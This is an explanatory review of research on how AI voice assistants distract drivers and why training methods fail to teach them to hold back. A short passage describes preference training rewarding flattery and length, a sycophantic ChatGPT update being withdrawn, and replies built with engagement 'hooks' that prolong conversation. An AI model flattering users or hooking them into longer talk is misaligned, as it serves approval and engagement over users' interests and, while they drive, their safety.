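# Training AI assistants to say less when the user's attention is needed elsewhere

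## What it means for an assistant to hold back

People now talk with AI assistants on phones, in earpieces and in cars while doing other things. Some of these activities, such as driving or measuring out a patient's drugs, are dangerous to do badly. *What Are You Doing?* (Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues, 2026), a study of in-car assistants by researchers at BMW and two German universities, describes driving as an "attention-critical" context. The term fits any situation where distracting the user from another task risks harm or serious error. The activity that needs the user's attention is the primary task, and talking to the assistant is the secondary task.

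A driver is coming down a slip road onto a busy motorway. The lane ends in 300 metres, and a lorry is level with the car. The driver asks the voice assistant for a restaurant near the hotel.

The assistant could list three restaurants with their ratings, prices and closing times, then ask whether the driver wants somewhere quiet or lively. It could give one line with the name of the best match and its distance from the hotel. It could hold that line until the car has merged and the traffic has settled. Or it could stay silent unless the driver asks again.

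Restraint means choosing to shorten, delay or withhold output because the user's attention is needed more elsewhere. When a driver is on a slip road, an assistant can show restraint by giving a one-line answer, holding its answer until later or staying silent, but not by answering in full. Half an hour later, on an empty stretch of road, the full answer may well be the best of the four.

Silence can itself distract a user who cannot tell whether the system heard the request. Kirmayr and colleagues call this state "ambiguous silence", an older term from research on speech interfaces. A driver in that state may repeat the question or look at the screen, and looking at the screen during a merge is worse than hearing a short sentence. Holding a message until it will disrupt the user less is called deferral. The held answer creates the same problem, because the driver hears nothing for the first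 twenty seconds. A one-word acknowledgement would probably fix this. Whether to hold back also depends on the request. If the driver had asked which lane leads to the airport, the answer would have helped with the driving, and holding it back would have been a mistake.

### Refusal, brevity and limits on use

An assistant refuses a request because of its content, usually because the answer could do harm. There is nothing wrong with a driver's request for restaurants, and the assistant can give the full list a minute later, after the driver has merged. Refusals are also often wordy. Three sentences explaining why the assistant will not discuss restaurants during a merge would take up about as much of the driver's attention as the list.

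General brevity is easily confused with holding back, but it doesn't depend on what the user is doing. *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models* (Cho, Jedema and colleagues, 2024) aims to make model replies suitable for listening. The version of OpenAI's GPT-4 it tested averaged 182 words per reply to everyday questions. At an ordinary speaking pace of 150 words a minute, that takes over a minute to say, and a car at 100 kilometres an hour covers two kilometres in that time. A system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) based on the habits of radio journalists cut the average to 37 words. This is a large improvement for anyone who has to listen, but 37 words still take fifteen seconds, or about 400 metres of motorway, and the instructions apply equally whether the driver is merging or parked. The replies will be too long at some merges and too short for a parked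 driver who wants to compare menus.

Limits on total use, such as a daily cap or a reminder to take a break, apply to a person's conversations in total. A driver who asks one question a week would never reach the cap but could still ask it at the worst possible moment. A cap might also cut off useful conversation. In reviewing earlier research, Monk, Ayala and colleagues (2026) note in *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent* that conversation may help drivers counter the monotony of a long drive.

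### Why talk takes capacity from driving

The case for voice assistants in cars rests on an intuition: driving occupies the eyes and hands, conversation occupies the ears and mouth, so the two should fit together. The psychologist Christopher Wickens spent three decades working out how far this is true. His multiple resource theory, which Wickens, in *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload* (2008), sets out in its mature form, replaces the idea of one general pool of mental effort with several partly separate pools. Tasks can differ along four dimensions:

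- the stage of processing: perceiving and thinking draw on different resources from choosing and carrying out an action;
- the code: spatial work differs from verbal work;
- the sense: hearing differs from seeing;
- within vision, the channel: focal vision reads signs and recognises objects, while ambient vision keeps track of motion and position across the whole visual field.

The more two tasks differ on these dimensions, the better a person can do both at once. Driving is mostly visual, spatial and manual, while conversation is auditory and verbal, so talking to an assistant should interfere less with driving than typing to it does. But Wickens explicitly says that tasks using different resources can still interfere with each other. A heard task and a seen task compete for common perceptual resources, and both require thought.

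Wickens also gives a simple way to score how much two tasks interfere. Each task gets a demand score of 0 if it is automatic, 1 if easy and 2 if difficult. The pair gets a further score from 0 to 4 for the number of dimensions on which the tasks draw on the same resource, so the total runs from 0 to 8. To illustrate, an easy road with a one-line answer would score 2 on demand alone, and a hard merge with a long answer and a question to think about would score the maximum of 4. Wickens and a colleague tested a version of the formula against a driving simulator experiment with nine combinations of road difficulty and display type. It accounted for 98% of the variance in how drivers responded to unexpected hazards, though this is less impressive given that there were only nine conditions to fit. The formula predicted lane keeping badly, partly because drivers protected it at the expense of other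 things and partly because they could hold a lane using ambient vision while looking elsewhere, which means a driver can stay in lane while becoming slower to notice hazards.

Cognitive load is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task takes up. Wickens distinguishes load below capacity, which leaves the person some room to handle surprises, from load above capacity, at which performance breaks down. The overlap between tasks determines how severe the breakdown is, but matters only above capacity. Merging into traffic pushes a driver towards that limit even when an assistant says nothing. The theory cannot be used to locate the limit exactly. Wickens offers the model for comparing conditions, and says it cannot establish that any particular level of performance is acceptable.

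The best-known demonstration that hands-free talk distracts people from another task is a dual-task experiment, which measures performance on one task alone and then alongside a second. In *Driven to Distraction* (Strayer and Johnston, 2001), 48 students followed a moving target with a joystick and pressed a brake button whenever it flashed red. Some of them also discussed the Clinton impeachment or an Olympic bribery scandal by phone with an experimenter in another room. While on the phone, they missed more than twice as many red signals and reacted more slowly to those they caught. The hands-free group did as badly as the handheld group. Performance didn't decline among students who listened to the radio, or among another group who listened to an audiobook closely enough to pass a test on it.

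The students reacted more slowly while talking than while listening to the other person, though both slowed them. In a second experiment, Strayer and Johnston had people track the target while repeating words they heard over the phone, which did not reliably hurt their tracking. Then they had people answer each word with a new one beginning with its last letter, so that "molar" might bring "robot". This did hurt their tracking, especially on the difficult course. Producing an answer interferes with another task more than hearing or repeating one does. *Talking-associated cognitive loads degrade the quality of gaze behavior* (Suzuki, Suzuki and Uehara, 2025) reports a similar pattern in eye movements. Its 30 participants took about half a second to settle their gaze on a target while listening to a novel or doing nothing else, and 1.2 seconds while answering questions.

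Neither study used a real car, and a political argument is more demanding than a restaurant tip. Still, both studies bear directly on the full answer in the scene. The driver mainly has to listen to the list of restaurants, but then has the harder task of thinking about the evening and composing a reply to the closing question.

A serious objection to applying all this to driving is that large studies of everyday driving, reviewed by Monk and colleagues, have not linked hands-free conversation to a higher risk of crashing. One likely reason is that drivers compensate by slowing down, leaving more room, or pausing the conversation when the driving gets complicated. If so, the pauses help keep conversation safe, and an assistant that keeps talking while the driver merges interferes with them.

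Compensation also depends on drivers noticing that they need it, and many do not. Horrey, Lesch and Garabet, in *Awareness of Performance Decrements Due to Distraction in Younger and Older Drivers*, had 40 people drive an instrumented van on a closed track while adding up numbers over a phone. Errors at a changing traffic light (failing to stop, or stopping past the line) rose from 26% to 48%, by the same amount with handheld and hands-free phones. The drivers then rated their own performance. Across the whole group, the drivers who thought their performance had dropped most were not the ones whose performance had dropped most. For stopping errors in the hands-free condition, drivers who reported the smallest drops tended to have the largest. Older men were a partial exception, but the evidence for this is weak because each subgroup had only about ten people. The arithmetic also came at a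 set pace without breaks, unlike a chat. Still, the result makes it hard to rely on drivers to say when they are too busy to listen.

### What a rater at a desk cannot see

An assistant's habits come largely from training, and the usual methods fail to account for when it should hold back. Developers start with a base model that has learned to predict text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company first trains this model on example replies written by people or existing models. The company then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The signals are meant to measure, among other things, whether users like the replies.

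Preference training is the part of this that pushes a model towards replies that people, or a model of their judgements, rate more highly. The work of rating is plain enough. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reproduces an early interface from the AI company Anthropic in which a rater chats with the model and picks the better of two possible answers. Since people cannot rate every reply the model will ever write, developers commonly use many such choices to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which replies people prefer. Its scores then guide the training of the assistant. In the standard form, the reward model gives a score r(x, y) to reply y to prompt x, and the probability that a rater prefers reply a to reply b is

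σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of 2 points means that the rater picks a about 88% of the time.

If the prompt x holds only the words of the request, r(x, y) gives the full answer the same score whether the driver is merging from a slip road or parked. The driver's interest is closer to v(x, y) − c(s, y), the value of the reply minus the burden it places on the driver in situation s. A rater at a desk can report only on being at a desk, where that burden is close to zero. Writing the driver's situation into the prompt would help somewhat, but the rater would still have to imagine the burden, and the drivers in the van could not judge it even while they were experiencing it.

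Cho and colleagues show how much a rater's situation can matter. They had some people read 80 GPT-4 replies and others listen to the same replies. On a scale from 0 to 2, the score for length fell from 1.70 among readers to 1.44 among listeners, nearly always because the reply was too long, a fault that readers had mostly missed. Helpfulness scores stayed level. However, the listeners had nothing else to attend to, and they often preferred a concise reply that ended in a follow-up question.

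*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a wider version of the problem, in which people judged a shopping chatbot before they knew how their purchases would turn out. Participants rated a model trained on immediate feedback 3.74 out of 5 at the end of the chat, but 2.65 once they learned whether the product met their needs. A second model, trained on ratings that took simulated outcomes into account, scored 3.69 and 3.71. The study isn't about attention, but its remedy could carry over if raters learned what the driver did next. They would need a measured outcome, such as a missed signal or late braking, because a rating from the driver would reflect the driver's own misjudgement.

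*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the other main training signal for tasks without checkable answers, the rubric, which is a list of criteria that experts write in advance. A rubric can explicitly limit the assistant to one sentence and no questions while the driver is merging. But the experts have to think of merging first, and *JudgmentBench* points out that rubrics tend to miss qualities their writers did not anticipate.

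### Three problems for a designer

To handle the slip road well, an assistant would have to recognise when the driver needs to concentrate, which it can't tell from the words of the request. An assistant in a car can use speed, steering, indicators and map position, but one on a phone in a nurse's pocket has very little information of this kind. Missing such a moment and wrongly detecting one both cause problems. Horrey and colleagues warn that when a system judges a driver too distracted and the driver disagrees, the driver may stop trusting and using it.

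An assistant that holds back would have to choose whether to say one line now, give a longer answer later, just acknowledge the user, or say nothing. The right choice depends on how urgent the information is, whether it helps with the user's main task, and how long the user is likely to be busy.

The assistant would also have to resist incentives to say more. Preference training can reward approval in ways that favour flattery and length. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update because it flattered users too much. Commercial pressure can have a similar effect. Companies track engagement, meaning how long, how often and how actively people use a product. A reply can raise engagement with a hook, which is anything that prolongs the conversation or invites a return beyond what the user asked for. Whether the question about a quiet or a lively restaurant is a hook or a sincere attempt to narrow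 the search, the driver has to think about it.

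## Talking to Gemini while driving

Gemini Live is the spoken mode of Google's assistant, Gemini. A driver can open it on the car's screen and talk with it for as long as they like. In a study on public roads, Monk and colleagues measured how much attention these conversations take. Three of the five researchers work for Exponent, an engineering consultancy, and two for Google. Google paid for the study, helped conceive it and had a part in the decision to publish it. The paper concludes that its findings support the "safe deployment" of such assistants in cars. That conclusion depends on whether hands-free phone calls are safe, which the study did not measure.

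### A quiet drive in Maryland

Exponent recruited 32 licensed drivers around Bowie, Maryland, to reach a target of 24. It excluded six for reasons including their driving ability, leaving early and equipment failure. The study group had three men and three women in each of four age bands, the oldest being 55 to 60. All already used a voice assistant at least three times a week.

The participants drove a Chevrolet Trailblazer around a fixed route that took about 72 minutes. The route avoided highways, had few stop signs and traffic lights, and had a top speed limit of 45 miles per hour (72 km/h). The researchers also chose start times with little traffic. The study therefore didn't cover more demanding driving, such as merging from a slip road beside a lorry.

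Each driver did five tasks, in an order that varied from person to person:

- following a route on the car's screen for five minutes, with the spoken directions turned off;
- talking to an experimenter on a hands-free call for about a minute and a half;
- asking Gemini for something that took a single reply, about 35 seconds in all;
- having a conversation with Gemini of at least two exchanges, which averaged just over two minutes;
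- doing a memory task called operation span, in which the driver judges whether sums such as "6/3 + 1 = 3" are true, hears a short word after each one, and after two to five rounds recalls the words in order.

The map stayed on the screen throughout. Following it with no other task served as the low end of the range, and the memory task served as the high end.

A driver can look at the road while thinking about something else, so the researchers measured cognitive load as well as where people looked. For cognitive load, they used a standard test called the detection response task (DRT). A small device on the driver's collarbone buzzed for one second at random intervals of three to five seconds, and the driver responded by pressing a switch strapped to the left middle finger. A press between 0.1 and 2.5 seconds after the buzz began was a hit, and anything else was a miss. People whose minds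 are busy miss more buzzes and respond more slowly to the rest. The drivers also wore eye-tracking glasses, which the researchers used to time every glance at the car's screen.

### Missed signals and short glances

| Task | Signals missed | Average glance at the screen | Average look at the road between glances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the map | 29% | 0.58 s | 10.8 s |
| Hands-free call | 43% | 0.60 s | 9.8 s |
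| Gemini, one reply | 45% | 0.70 s | 3.9 s |
| Gemini, conversation | 43% | 0.63 s | 7.4 s |
| Memory task | 52% | 0.48 s | 19.1 s |

Drivers talking to Gemini or on the phone missed about 50% more signals than drivers who only had the map to follow. Average response times rose from 0.89 seconds with the map to 0.99 in a Gemini conversation and 1.03 in the memory task. The miss rates are the better guide here because drivers missed more than a fifth of the signals in every condition, and the international standard for the DRT advises against relying on response times alone above that level.

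Drivers missed 29% of the signals while only following a map, which is a lot. One possible reason is that this task, the low end of the range, was harder than plain driving. Monk and colleagues say that drivers who normally hear spoken directions may have looked at the screen more without them. If so, the study understates how much talking adds to driving with no map at all. The DRT can rank tasks by how much capacity they take, but the number of missed buzzes on the collarbone doesn't show how many hazards a driver would overlook.

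The comparison with the phone call is inexact, even though the percentages match. With so few drivers, the true difference could be several percentage points either way. Monk and colleagues also acknowledge that the DRT is good at separating very easy tasks from very hard ones but poor at distinguishing between moderate ones. They say that both ways of using Gemini loaded drivers less than the memory task did. Their statistics support this for conversations, but for single questions the gap between 45% and 52% was not statistically significant.

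Load neither rose nor fell as conversations went on. Miss rates and response times did not change with the number of exchanges, up to 14, or with time, up to six minutes. A longer answer therefore keeps the driver at the same raised load for longer. At the test's average of one buzz every four seconds, a driver would miss about two more signals during a one-minute answer than during a minute with the map, and about six more during a three-minute conversation than during three minutes with the map. Shortening an answer would reduce the total demand on the driver's attention roughly in proportion to the time saved.

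Average glance times were all far below two seconds, the limit that US guidelines set for single glances at built-in screens, though an average can hide a few long glances. Glances were longest when drivers asked a single question, and drivers looked back at the road for only 3.9 seconds between them. Monk and colleagues cite earlier research in which six seconds was enough for drivers to rebuild their picture of the road, and drivers looked at the road for at least that long between glances in every other task. Single questions probably did worse because drivers had to tap the screen twice to start Gemini and could tap it again to stop. In a 35-second exchange, they spent 5.6 seconds looking at the screen. If a driver only wants the name of a restaurant, even a very short answer may not justify the looking needed to open the assistant.

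Drivers barely noticed the extra load of a phone call or a conversation with Gemini. On a scale from 1 to 5, their median rating for mental effort was 1 for both, the same as for following the map, although they missed far more signals than they did with the map. The median for the memory task was 4.5. Monk and colleagues describe the ratings as generally in line with the measurements. That is true of the memory task, but at the level of load an assistant creates, the ratings look more like those of the drivers on Horrey's test track, who were poor judges of their own distraction.

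The study provides little evidence about restraint by the assistant. When a student driver stopped abruptly in front of the test car, the experimenter paused the Gemini and phone tasks until the participant felt ready to continue. The researchers could also drop trials with unusually difficult traffic, and they used practice runs to fill the gaps. The results may therefore leave out the moments when driving needed the most attention.

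The researchers also didn't test a version of Gemini that was told to say less. The single-reply task limited the number of replies, not their length. Comparing Gemini's usual answers with one-sentence answers, on the same roads with the same drivers, would have shown how much shorter answers reduce the load on drivers. The study's results only cover the load from Gemini as Google built it.

### The phone call as a yardstick

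The argument for safe deployment has two steps. Gemini loads drivers about as much as a hands-free call, and hands-free calls do not raise the risk of crashing. The evidence for the second step comes from naturalistic driving studies, in which researchers put cameras and sensors in volunteers' cars and let them drive as usual. The researchers then compare what drivers were doing just before crashes with what they were doing at ordinary moments. The result is an odds ratio:

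odds ratio = (crashes with talking ÷ crashes without) ÷ (ordinary moments with talking ÷ ordinary moments without)

A ratio of 1 means that talking was no more common before crashes than at other times.

*The prevalence of and crash risk associated with primarily cognitive secondary tasks* (Dingus, Owens and colleagues, 2019) analysed recordings of 3,454 drivers to study activities that occupy the mind without needing the eyes or hands. Taken together, these activities did not raise the odds of a crash compared with all driving, but they did raise them significantly compared with a stricter baseline. "All driving" includes times when people were texting, eating or half asleep, so an activity can match that average and still be riskier than driving with full attention. Monk and colleagues cite the paper among their evidence that conversation adds no risk. Gregory Fitch, one of the two Google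 researchers on the Gemini study, also co-authored the Dingus paper, so the Gemini study is not an independent check on it.

*The Effects of Cognitive Executive Load on Driving Crashes and Near-Crashes*, a 2022 Virginia Tech thesis based on naturalistic driving data, found that mentally demanding activities raised young drivers' odds of a crash or near-crash compared with driving without any secondary task. Doing two such activities at once raised the odds more than doing one. The thesis did not find this effect in other age groups.

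These studies make it unlikely that hands-free conversation is anywhere near as dangerous as texting. They don't rule out a smaller added risk, or a larger one in some groups. Monk and colleagues make a stronger claim, that only distractions involving the eyes and hands raise crash risk.

### Distraction after the conversation ends

The psychologist David Strayer, whose phone experiments with Johnston appear in the previous section, spent years measuring distraction with colleagues at the University of Utah. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity that the American Automobile Association set up, paid for much of the work. The group built a five-point scale on which plain driving scores 1 and the operation span task, the same memory test that Exponent used, scores 5. Half of the score comes from the DRT and half from drivers' ratings of their workload. A result x converts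 to the scale like this:

score = 1 + 4 × (x − plain driving) ÷ (memory task − plain driving)

The University of Utah's *Up to 27 seconds of inattention after talking to your car* (2015), which includes the AAA Foundation's news release, gives scores of 1.2 for listening to the radio, 1.7 for an audiobook and 2.3 for a hands-free call. The foundation regards a score of 2 or more as potentially dangerous, and that includes the hands-free call, which Monk and colleagues use as a benchmark for safety. Researchers could therefore agree about every missed signal in the Gemini study and still disagree about whether talking to Gemini while driving is safe enough.

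*Talking to your car can drive you to distraction* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2016) tested 257 drivers in ten 2015 car models. On residential streets with a 25 mph limit, the drivers used voice commands to call a contact, dial a number or tune the radio. The systems averaged 3.34 on the scale and ranged from 2.37 to 4.57. Five days of practice at home reduced the distraction, but it remained large. Older drivers' responses were 18% slower than younger drivers' when they were only driving, and 30% slower when they were also using the voice system. The Gemini study included nobody over 60.

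Much of that load came from systems that misheard people or required exact wording, and Gemini should do better on both counts. But accuracy doesn't remove all of the load. In an earlier laboratory study, Strayer and colleagues tested a message system that never misheard, because an experimenter secretly typed in what the driver said. Listening to messages scored about the same as a phone call, but composing replies raised the score to 3.

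The group's best-known finding concerns what happens after the task is over. When drivers had finished with the voice system and were only driving, their responses to the DRT light stayed slower than normal for up to 27 seconds. Strayer and colleagues fitted a curve to the recovery:

response time = e^6.6915 × n^(−0.1878) milliseconds,

where n counts three-second intervals since the task ended. This gives about 805 milliseconds in the first interval, 595 in the fifth and 533 in the ninth. Recovery is quick at first and then slow. On the five-point scale, drivers were at 3 after nine seconds and at 2, around the level of a phone call, after fifteen. The university's release gives 27 seconds for the highly distracting systems and 15 for the moderately distracting ones, so 27 is closer to a worst case than to a typical figure.

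Part of the delay may come from the test itself, since the drivers knew another task was coming and may have been half waiting for it. But later simulator work by Strayer's group also suggests a delay. Drivers did a distracting counting task and then had 45 seconds to recover. Scientific American reports that in the most difficult traffic, their pupils stayed dilated, a sign of mental effort, for the whole 45 seconds.

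In 27 seconds, a car travels about 300 metres at 25 mph and 750 metres at 100 km/h. Strayer and colleagues point out that sending a message at a red light may therefore still affect the driver after the light turns green. Similarly, if an assistant finishes listing restaurants just as the lane begins to end on a slip road, the driver may still be thinking about them during the merge. An assistant that defers speech would have to stay quiet in the seconds before a difficult moment as well as during it. Monk and colleagues did not report how long drivers took to recover from talking to Gemini.

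### How talk can slow drivers without more crashes

The experiments and the crash data may both be right. In the Utah and Exponent studies, a researcher told drivers when to start each task. On ordinary roads, drivers decide when to start and can wait for an easy stretch. Suppose, for illustration, that people talk at times when the risk of a crash is 20% lower than average, and that talking raises the risk at those times by 25%. The risk while talking is then 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.0 times the average. The odds ratio would show no added risk, even though talking had raised the risk by 25%.

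Drivers also compensate during a conversation, for example by pausing it. If these habits explain the good safety record, that record carries over to Gemini only if drivers can manage Gemini as well as they manage a caller. The Exponent study could not test this because its drivers were told to keep to the speed limit and could not choose when to talk. Monk and colleagues list the lack of choice as a limitation. Real drivers may well do better with Gemini than those in the study, because they could wait for a red light or a quiet road. But an assistant can also make compensation harder. A follow-up question puts pressure on the driver to reply, and a proactive assistant, which can start speaking without being asked, takes away the driver's choice of when to talk. Incoming phone calls do that too, but a ringing phone is easy to ignore, unlike an assistant that has already started speaking.

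In the Gemini study, talking to Gemini put about as much load on drivers as a phone call did. But the drivers were regular users of voice assistants on quiet suburban roads, with an experimenter ready to pause the task. The study therefore doesn't establish that Gemini is safe to deploy, and it is weak evidence about motorway merges, older drivers or an assistant that speaks first.

### Talk that helps

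Some talk seems to improve driving. In *ChatGPT on the Road*, Bond, Choe and colleagues (2025) put 40 people in a motion simulator at Virginia Tech for three drives of about 15 minutes each. On one drive they had no assistant. On another, a recorded voice made a sympathetic remark after each of four incidents, such as a car cutting in. On the third, a ChatGPT-based assistant called CARA made the same remarks and could also hold a conversation. With CARA, drivers' lane position varied about 16% less than on either of the other drives, and they accelerated and braked more evenly. Since the recorded voice made identical remarks, the difference probably came from drivers being able to reply.

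By design, CARA said nothing until the driver called "Hey, CARA", apart from a short introduction and remarks after incidents. Not counting replies to those remarks, drivers made 251 requests and comments, an average of about six per person in a quarter of an hour, and a few people never spoke to it. Bond and colleagues suggest that drivers may have saved their conversations for easier stretches, and this kind of compensation is needed to explain the results of the naturalistic studies. The experiment is better evidence for an assistant that waits than for one that talks.

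The researchers also did not run a DRT, which would have provided the measure that matters most here. They recorded steering, speed and lane position. Wickens found that drivers can hold their lane while becoming slower to notice hazards, so steadier steering does not show that CARA's users were more alert to a child running into the road. The drivers averaged 24 years old, the road had no turns, and CARA failed to deal adequately with about 35% of requests. Most participants who gave a clear ranking still liked CARA best, which is a poor guide to safety but suggests that an assistant can stay silent most of the time without annoying people.

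Other recent simulator tests suggest that the effect of speech depends on how an assistant delivers it and how busy the driver already is. In *Driving with voices* (2025), 84 people heard spoken reminders in different styles and pitches. A cold alto voice, which the study calls "frozen", produced more stress and a higher reported load. NC State University's *How simple prompts can make partially automated cars safer* (2025) describes a study of cars that partly drive themselves but need a person to watch the road and take over. Answering questions about the drive and receiving takeover alerts helped people do both better when they were free to choose whether to do something else. The benefit disappeared when the researchers paid them to solve difficult anagrams. Prompts about the road can bring back attention that has wandered, but they seem to do little for someone already absorbed in a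 demanding task.

Sleepy drivers have the opposite problem. In *Effects of Adopting Voice Assistants Countermeasures on Alerting Drowsy Drivers Across Age*, Zhang, Carsten and colleagues (2025) asked 29 men to stay awake for 16 hours and then follow a lorry along a dark simulated highway, once a week for five weeks. When a driver rated his sleepiness at 7 or more out of 9 and did badly on a vigilance test, he was given one of five conditions for about three and a half minutes: silence, a poem in French (which none of the men understood), a series of well-known Chinese poems, Chinese poetry to repeat line by line, or Chinese poetry in which he answered each line with the next from memory. The men believed they were dealing with a voice assistant, but an experimenter was playing recordings.

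Afterwards, sleepiness averaged 8.0 in the men who had heard nothing, 6.3 in those who had repeated lines and 5.3 in those who had supplied the next line. Just listening reduced sleepiness much less. The men's position in the lane varied about a quarter less while they were repeating lines than with no help.

This contrasts with Strayer and Johnston's students, who tracked a target well while repeating words but badly while producing new ones. The effort of finding the next word or line drew the students' attention away from tracking, but it roused men who had too little to do to stay awake. Zhang and colleagues still warn that too much mental load could distract the driver. They measured sleepiness straight after the poems, so the study does not show how long the benefit lasts, and a driver who feels better for ten minutes may put off a nap he needs.

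The experimenter in that study stayed silent until both the driver's own rating and his vigilance score showed that he was drowsy. An assistant in a real car would need signals at least as good, because a driver who is slow to respond may be either drowsy or overloaded, and speaking up could help a drowsy driver but harm an overloaded one.

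## Passengers who stop talking when traffic gets hard

Passengers sometimes talk less, or stop talking, as driving gets harder, which psychologists call conversation suppression. For example, a friend in the front seat can also see the lorry beside the slip road, and may trail off until the car has merged. A caller on the phone usually carries on talking. Anyone building an assistant would want to know what the friend perceives that the caller doesn't.

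Crundall, Bains and colleagues (2005) looked for suppression on real roads. *Distractive effects of cellphone use* (Charlton, 2008) reports that passengers in their study talked more slowly as drivers approached demanding or hazardous situations, and some stopped talking altogether, while people on the phone did neither. The researchers didn't measure driving, so they couldn't tell whether this helped the drivers.

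*An Examination of the Effects of Videophones on Driving and Conversation Performance* (Mackenzie, 2011) describes an experiment by Drews, Pasupathi and Strayer (2008) in which 48 people drove on a simulated motorway and were told to leave it after a particular rest area. For half of the drive, they swapped stories of narrow escapes with a partner, who was either beside them or on the phone. Drivers on the phone were four times as likely to miss the exit, and they kept their lane less well. Passengers brought up the traffic more often than callers did, and a remark about traffic led to twice as many further turns of talk about it as in phone conversations.

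The passengers in that study did not slow the conversation down overall. As the road got busier, they and their drivers used shorter words, though Mackenzie suspects that exclamations account for some of this. The drivers' speech rates are more useful to a designer. Drivers with a passenger spoke less as the driving got harder, while those on the phone spoke more when traffic went from light to moderate. An assistant that treated fluent talk as a sign of spare attention would have misjudged them.

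### A partner who could see the road

Samuel Charlton, a psychologist at the University of Waikato in New Zealand, tested whether seeing the road is enough. He put 64 drivers in a real BMW facing three large screens. They drove 25 kilometres of simulated rural highway with five hazards: a busy junction, a parked car pulling out, a one-lane bridge, road works and a landslip. A quarter of them drove alone. The others talked for the whole drive, about 24 minutes, on any subject they liked, mostly with someone they already knew. The partner either sat in the passenger seat or talked on a hands-free phone from next door, with or without a large window onto the simulator. Charlton also published this experiment as a journal article, *Driving while conversing*.

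Charlton transcribed the conversations from 15 seconds before each hazard to 5 seconds after it. Passengers paused more than callers, spoke in shorter bursts and were more likely to mention the hazard. Lone drivers crashed least, with 1 of the 16 crashing at least once, compared with 5 of the 16 with a passenger and three quarters of those on an ordinary phone call. Afterwards, the phone group recalled 46% of the hazards and the lone drivers 76%. Charlton infers that many of the phone drivers noticed a hazard only if they hit something.

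The partners at the window could see everything on the road, and some of them mentioned the hazards, but they rarely paused. At the one-lane bridge, 11 of their 16 drivers followed a path that would have hit the bridge or another vehicle. The same number did so in the ordinary phone group, compared with 3 drivers who had a passenger. Charlton concludes that going quiet probably helps a driver more than pointing out the danger.

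These partners may have kept talking because they couldn't see the driver's face. The window was behind the driver's shoulder, so they could see the road but may have missed the frown or stiffening that tells a passenger to wait. Another possible reason is phone etiquette. Mackenzie points out that friends in a car can sit happily in silence, whereas a silent phone call seems to have gone wrong. Charlton's experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

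In *Providing Views of the Driving Scene to Drivers' Conversation Partners*, Gaspar, Street and colleagues (2014) gave the driver's remote conversation partner live video of both the road and the driver's face. The simulated highway was busy, and other vehicles merged without warning. Partners with the video spoke in shorter utterances than ordinary callers and referred to traffic more. Collisions fell to the same level as with a passenger.

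Accounts differ on how much of the harm the video removed. According to the paper's abstract, people collided as often with the video as when driving alone. But a University of Illinois press release about the same experiment, *Talking while driving safest with someone who can see what you see*, reports that driving alone was safest. It also reports that an ordinary call more than tripled the likelihood of a collision and that the video cut collisions by 40 or 50 percent. Half of a tripled risk is still one and a half times the original, so the press release looks right that driving alone was safest.

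The partner may not need a full view of the traffic. In *Characterizing the Effect of Videophone Conversations on Intersection Driving Performance*, Gaspar, Carbonari and colleagues repeated the comparison at junctions, using 30 pairs of younger adults and 30 pairs of older ones (average age 67). This time the video showed the driver's face and the view straight ahead, but not cars coming from the left or right. Partners with the video still mentioned traffic more often than partners on a voice call. Drivers also pulled out sooner when their partner had the video than they did on a voice call, and older drivers benefited as much as younger ones.

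The researchers treat a long wait at a junction as a sign of slow decision-making, but it could equally be a sign of caution. They also counted remarks about traffic here, not the pauses that seemed to matter in Charlton's experiment. Still, designers can use their suggestion that it may be enough for the partner to know a junction is coming.

Mackenzie also tested a videophone, in Charlton's simulator, and found no significant advantage over an ordinary call. She had abandoned a first version of the experiment because people weren't driving normally. Two experiments from one other laboratory did find an advantage for the video link.

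### What 93 studies averaged together

All of this must be weighed against the much larger body of evidence in *Does Talking on a Cell Phone, With a Passenger, or Dialing Affect Driving Performance?* (Caird and colleagues, 2018), which combined 93 studies with 4,382 participants. Talking on a phone, handheld or hands-free, slowed reactions, made people miss more signals and led to more collisions. Talking to a passenger had effects of similar size. Monk and colleagues take this to mean that conversation impairs a driver about as much wherever the other person is.

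The disagreement seems to depend on whether the experiments let passengers talk as they would in a real car. Mackenzie reviewed 12 earlier comparisons of phone and passenger conversation. Seven found no difference, and most of those did not let people adjust the conversation to the demands of the driving. In one, by Consiglio and colleagues (2003), an experimenter asked scripted questions while the participant waited to brake for a red lamp, which came on 10 to 20 seconds into each trial. A considerate passenger would have kept quiet throughout. In another, by Amado and Ulupinar (2005), participants answered evenly spaced general knowledge and arithmetic questions, and none of them had a driving licence. The five comparisons that found a difference put a passenger in the front seat and used real phones, and most let the conversation vary with the traffic.

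In one awkward exception, Rivardo and colleagues (2008) let pairs of students chat freely about their holidays, and the drivers did worse when the passenger could see the screen than when the passenger faced backwards. The recordings weren't good enough to show whether anyone had paused. Charlton supervised Mackenzie's thesis. Criticisms of seven studies can't account for an average across 93 studies.

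The two sets of results are compatible. Passengers who can see the road can hold back when traffic gets hard, but many don't, and some experiments didn't let them. Gaspar, Carbonari and colleagues cite work in which passengers who talked about something other than the driving were as harmful as callers. The average from Caird and colleagues is therefore a fair estimate for an assistant that talks at its own pace regardless of traffic. Charlton's passengers give some idea of what a more responsive assistant might achieve, though drivers still did worse with them than in silence.

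### Phones and cars that hold back

Engineers have tried to build this responsiveness into machines. Charlton describes an earlier phone, tested by Wood and Hurwitz (2005), that gave three short beeps and then suspended the call. Drivers using it reported less workload and reacted faster when the car in front slowed down.

Charlton then tested a simpler system that kept the call connected and played warning beeps. The phone beeped once when the driver was 300 metres from a hazard, three times at 200 metres, and five times at both 100 and 50 metres. The beeps depended only on the distance to a hazard already stored in the system. The callers couldn't see the road but could hear the beeps, and one asked, "Are you through the hazard yet?" The 18 new pairs of participants paused much more often and began talking about the road. The drivers had four crashes in total, compared with 18 among the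 16 drivers on an ordinary call.

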